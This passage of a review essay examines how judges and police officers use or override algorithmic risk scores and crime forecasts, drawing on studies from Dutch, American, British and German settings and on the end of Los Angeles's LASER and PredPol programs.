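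The data staff Fest and colleagues studied cared about fairness and privacy but tended to place responsibility elsewhere, with about 85 percent pointing to the many other people involved, such as managers, reviewers and the officer who makes the final decision. One said that machine learning "decides what you get to see, so you decide what to pursue", which fairly describes how an earlier choice can shape a later one that remains formally free. Fest and colleagues also cite research showing that Dutch street officers still have considerable discretion, so their study is better evidence that data staff gained discretion than that anyone else lost it.

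In *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) studied how one police station in a large Dutch city used crime forecasts. Over 31 months she spent 565 hours observing intelligence officers and conducted 33 interviews with them and with data scientists, police managers and patrol officers. The Dutch police had built their own software, the Crime Anticipation System, which estimated the risk of crimes such as burglary in each square of a map. It used 47 predictors, including the time since the last burglary and the average house price. The developers left out data on individuals to prevent profiling.

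Intelligence officers, who had previously looked things up for colleagues, now had to explain the forecasts to managers. At first they just copied out long lists of predictions, which the managers found useless. Then they tried to work out why the software made each prediction. The data scientists could give them the list of variables but not the reason for a particular colored square. The officers did find a likely reason why the software forecast so many burglaries for the morning. If residents were out from eight until six, the burglary report gave that whole period, but the software apparently used only the starting time. The officers proposed another method, but the data scientists refused to switch.

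The intelligence officers began to edit the forecasts, cutting them from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. At the managers' request, they also added possible suspects, which put back the kind of information about individuals that the developers had deliberately kept out. This is the clearest case of displacement in either study, because people later in the process made a choice that the designers had ruled out in the software.

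Later the intelligence officers largely stopped relying on the forecasts. They had an Excel-based tool built to analyze past police reports, formed their own view of the problem, and gave managers a single slide of advice that did not state its source. "We should keep these choices away from police management," the head of their department said. The managers usually followed the advice and never noticed the change.

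The managers could have asked where the advice came from, so they gave up influence because they weren't interested, not because the software constrained them. Waardenburg studied one station, and others may have used the forecasts differently. Still, an auditor who examined only the algorithm would not have learned why patrols had gone to a certain street.

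## What later studies confirm and what they qualify

Brayne and Christin found resistance in one police department and one court. Researchers who have since studied other courts and police forces agree that officials still decide for themselves after a tool is introduced, but they have found less support for the idea that officials mostly avoid the tools. Many judges use the scores when it suits them, and some police officers have welcomed the tools.

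### Judges who use the scores selectively

The closest follow-up on courts is Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), published in the same journal. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. They were 44 percent of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings there, a high share for a group that seldom agrees to interviews. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and observed 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

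A judge might rely on a score in one case and set it aside in the next, although Esthappan had expected judges either to welcome the scores or to dismiss them. Their use of scores varied partly because they had little time, with a typical hearing lasting about five minutes. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said he liked to work out why a score was high, but found scores most useful when he had no time to read the file. Judge Williams thought she learned much only from very high or very low scores.

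Judges also had to impose the least restrictive conditions that would protect the public, and they often thought a score got this balance wrong. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. The defendant's long criminal record had produced a high score, which she disregarded. The tool also took no account of weapons, and months later Esthappan watched her detain a defendant with a low score because the case involved an extended ammunition magazine.

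Judges also had to consider public opinion. In two of the counties they stood for re-election, and several judges feared releasing someone who went on to hurt a person. A score gave them some protection from blame. At the start of most hearings Esthappan observed, the judge announced that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges who departed from a score said they were ruling "despite" it and briefly gave their reasons.

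Using the scores selectively has different effects from ignoring them. Suppose a judge wants to detain ten defendants, five with high scores and five with low ones. The judge cites the score for the five high scorers and the seriousness of the charge for the other five. All ten go to jail, as they would have without the tool, but half of the decisions now seem to rest on statistics, which may make them harder for a defense lawyer to challenge. The score might also change the decision of a hurried judge who reads nothing else.

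Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimize punitive sanctions. The interviews are strong evidence that judges used scores selectively, but weaker evidence that this mostly made them harsher. The 62-year-old defendant benefited when Judge Garcia disregarded the score. Judge Hall said he sometimes cited a score to justify setting bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. Esthappan's argument that selective use made judges harsher depends more on incentives, because the public may punish a judge for a release that goes wrong but hardly anyone notices an unnecessary detention. That is plausible, but as Esthappan acknowledges, the interviews do not systematically show how scores affected outcomes.

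Findings differ on how much judges want protection from blame. In *Uncertainty, Risk and the Use of Algorithms in Policy Decisions*, an American case study, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) found that risk tools had deeply changed local decision-making. They attributed this mainly to the tools' giving officials a statistical prediction where they had previously faced plain uncertainty. The chance to shift blame to the algorithm seemed to matter much less. Local politics may explain some of the difference, because the judges in Esthappan's study seemed most worried about public criticism in the two counties where bail reform had become a political fight. Officials may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they are shifting blame.

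Judges in Esthappan's southern county doubted the scores more than judges elsewhere did, and they were largely unfamiliar with the pretrial officers who prepared them. So a court might change how judges receive a tool, without changing the tool itself, by introducing them to these officers.

### Agreement with a score and use of it

The most direct challenge to the resistance thesis comes from a survey of judges, prosecutors, defenders and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions, reported in DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues' *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (2019). According to Esthappan's summary, 63 percent of the judges always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent usually decided in line with the tool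 without usually agreeing with it. In later interviews for DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues' *The Intuitive-Override Model*, judges called the scores valuable but doubted their accuracy, and they used them differently from case to case.

These figures weaken Brayne and Christin's account less than they seem to, because a judge can agree with a tool without using it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied court records of 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended release in about 84 percent of the cases, and 83 percent of all defendants got out before trial. A judge who never opened the risk report and released 83 percent of defendants at random would have matched its recommendation about 72 percent of the time. The real judges matched it 82 percent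 of the time. The tool may not explain even that ten-point difference, since a judge who skipped the score but read the defendant's criminal record would be using much of the same information.

The same records contain better evidence that judges responded to the tool. It added up points for the risk of a new arrest and sorted the totals into six levels, and only the top level triggered a recommendation to detain. Defendants just above and below the cutoff for that level were nearly alike, but the release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points at the cutoff. At least some judges must therefore have read the reports.

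Judges still overrode the tool often. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. Because the tool recommended release far more often than detention, harsh overrides were about as common as lenient ones, at about 10 percent and 9 percent of all cases.

Overrides were more common elsewhere. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that judges departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time (Garrett and Monahan 2020, *Judging Risk*). The findings closest to Brayne and Christin's are in Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine*, where Pennsylvania judges did not use their state's sentencing tool.

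Judges' response to a risk assessment tool can change over time, as it did in Kentucky. According to The Intercept's (2020) summary of a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. An ethnographer might have concluded that judges had accepted the tool or that they were resisting it, depending on whether the visit took place early on or in 2016. Court records don't show what the judges were thinking, but Esthappan links the reversal to fading support from the court bureaucracy. This would fit Brayne and Christin's claim that managerial pressure matters, and would extend it to judges.

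### Whether the judges were right to depart

Many court professionals defend their resistance by saying that they can see things in a case that a score misses. Angelova and colleagues tested a similar claim. This is hard to test because nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offense if released.

They got around this by relying on how cases were assigned. Each case went to whichever judge was on shift, which was close to random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took everyone below a given score and compared judges who had released different shares of them. They extended the trend across judges to estimate how often this group would have missed court or been rearrested if all of them had been released. Repeating this for many cut-off scores let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release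 rate, so that a judge would not look bad merely for releasing more people.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by overriding it at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

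The good and bad judges used the information in the score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to bad news. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

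New arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so a judge could be right about a defendant and still look wrong. The results were similar, though, when the researchers counted only missed court dates. A more serious limit is that these judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing and rarely asked the defendant anything, so we can't learn from the study how well a judge would do after questioning the defendant and hearing both lawyers. Still, the study shows that a judge's confidence in spotting exceptions is poor evidence of being able to spot them.

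### Police forces outside Los Angeles

Nobody has published a comparable test of police officers' overrides in the forces discussed here, so the evidence on police consists mainly of interviews and some observation.

For *The uberization of policing*, Ajay Sandhu and Peter Fussey interviewed 40 people in four British police organizations in 2017 and 2019. Much of what they heard resembles what Brayne and Christin report from Los Angeles. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for predicting domestic violence said it pointed her to people and places she already expected trouble from. An officer who specialized in such cases felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace his expertise.

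The managers had expected this. A chief inspector who was helping to develop the software wanted it to guide officers by smartphone, as Uber guides its drivers, and proposed giving them points for visiting a hotspot and for completing a task there. The force could then publish the scores. Some officers were already switching the software on but rarely following it, which adapts the foot-dragging that Brayne and Christin described to a new kind of monitoring.

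But these officers were describing what they did or would do, and Sandhu and Fussey did not measure how often officers followed a forecast. The interviewees also included developers and strategists who might never have to follow one. The researchers asked interviewees about benefits and limitations, and then how they planned to deal with the limitations, which probably encouraged the interviewees to dwell on faults.

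Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, found a more favorable reception in a mid-sized English force. Since 2016, the force had used software to score suspects and convicted offenders. The software estimated the risk of reoffending from the last two years of records and multiplied it by a harm score, in which a murder counted for 100 points and a burglary for 40. Harm points added up over a person's whole criminal career, so old offenses never dropped out of the score, unlike old police contacts in Operation LASER.

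The force had adopted the scores after budget cuts, and officers worried that they had too many cases and would miss someone dangerous. One offender manager liked that the software brought up people the team had not seen before. A chief inspector recalled a fight between two brothers that the officers on the scene had not thought serious. A high score led someone to look into the younger brother's history, and the force then took stronger precautions.

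The same chief inspector also feared the scores, because if someone came to harm and the warning had been on the system, people would ask, "Why didn't you do it?" Officers therefore felt they had to look at a high score even if they decided to do nothing. They still kept plenty of discretion, because they filtered the list by area, age or offense, read the case files behind the scores, and chose whom they had time for.

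They also found mistakes. One woman was on the most-wanted list because police had arrested her along with more than 20 others in a murder inquiry, although she was never charged. The software was supposed to count only convictions and cases awaiting a court decision, so her arrest should not have raised her score. Officers checked the records and took her off the list.

Marciniak interviewed only seven people, in 2018, and chose them from a list of "power users" that a manager at the force supplied. Colleagues who disliked the software were unlikely to be on that list. The interviews show that some officers can use a score willingly and critically, but not how common such officers were. Marciniak also did not observe the meetings where the force set its priorities.

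*Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, by Simon Egbert and Elena Esposito, follows burglary forecasts in Germany from a state police office to local stations. It draws on 47 interviews and about 75 hours of fieldwork. Each week the software scored the risk of burglary in neighborhoods of around 400 households. The state office set almost no rules for how local police should use the results, because it wanted officers to accept the forecasts and not feel that the software controlled their work.

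Local units often did nothing with the forecasts, but some police found uses for them. In one district, neighborhood officers walked through the forecast areas, warned residents and asked them to report anything suspicious, while crime-prevention staff displayed better locks and windows at stands in marketplaces.

If officers avoided forecasts mainly because they feared monitoring, we would expect lightly monitored officers to use them readily. The officers in this study often didn't, which suggests that light monitoring is not enough to get forecasts used. However, busy city stations also lacked time to patrol the forecast areas, and the study had no closely monitored stations for comparison. Because the researchers followed the forecasts to the stations, their evidence about use is better than interviews alone could provide, although they give no figure for how many forecasts led to action.

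### What happened to the Los Angeles tools

The LAPD no longer uses either of the systems Brayne studied. It ended LASER after a 2019 audit found gross inconsistencies in how officers applied it, and it stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a review of the ethics literature. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021.

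PredPol had faced years of local opposition in Los Angeles and national criticism over racial bias, so officers' foot-dragging probably wasn't what ended it there. Given what the audit found, officers' discretion may have played a larger part in ending LASER than in ending PredPol. The department still intended to use data, and its strategic plan for 2019–2021 put "enhancing data-driven policing" first among its activities for reducing crime.

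PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and stopped describing its product as predictive. Egbert and Esposito recount that it emphasized "patrol operations management" instead. Officers had suspected the software of serving their managers, and the company was now selling it as a management tool. In the fall of 2023, the police-technology company SoundThinking acquired parts of Geolitica, planning to build its forecasting into a product called ResourceRouter.

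### Pressure, data entry and the cost of ignoring a score

Esthappan's interviews ended in July 2023 and the British police interviews in 2019, so any claim about how officials receive these tools in late 2026 is partly guesswork. It helps to look separately at the conditions that Brayne and Christin thought shaped resistance.

Judges in most places still face little managerial pressure. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) report in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* that the vast majority of jurisdictions with these tools offer the recommendations as advice and generally cannot require judges to follow them. While that remains true, selective use is likely to continue. Pressure on police varies more than a comparison between one department and one court could show. The German state office deliberately avoided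 it, while the British chief inspector wanted to score officers on their obedience.

How much staff can adjust the data depends on who enters it. In three of Esthappan's four courts, the tools used defendants' answers in interviews, and pretrial officers still had some choice in how to record them. The fourth tool used only criminal history, but officers there added interview material to the case file. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers who disagreed with the algorithm could openly recommend an override with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. This is evidence against the idea that staff who work around a tool are usually trying to help the defendant.

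Officers in the English force had much less room to adjust a score because the software took its data straight from police records. They could correct errors but do little else. Discretion had moved to whoever made the original record, where a single tick box determined whether a person was listed as a suspect or a witness.

Brayne and Christin's claim that legal professionals could ignore the tools without consequences needs the most revision. An elected judge who ignores a high score and releases the defendant may have to answer for it if that person is arrested again, much as the English chief inspector feared having to answer for a missed warning. The judge runs no such risk by ignoring a low score and detaining the defendant.
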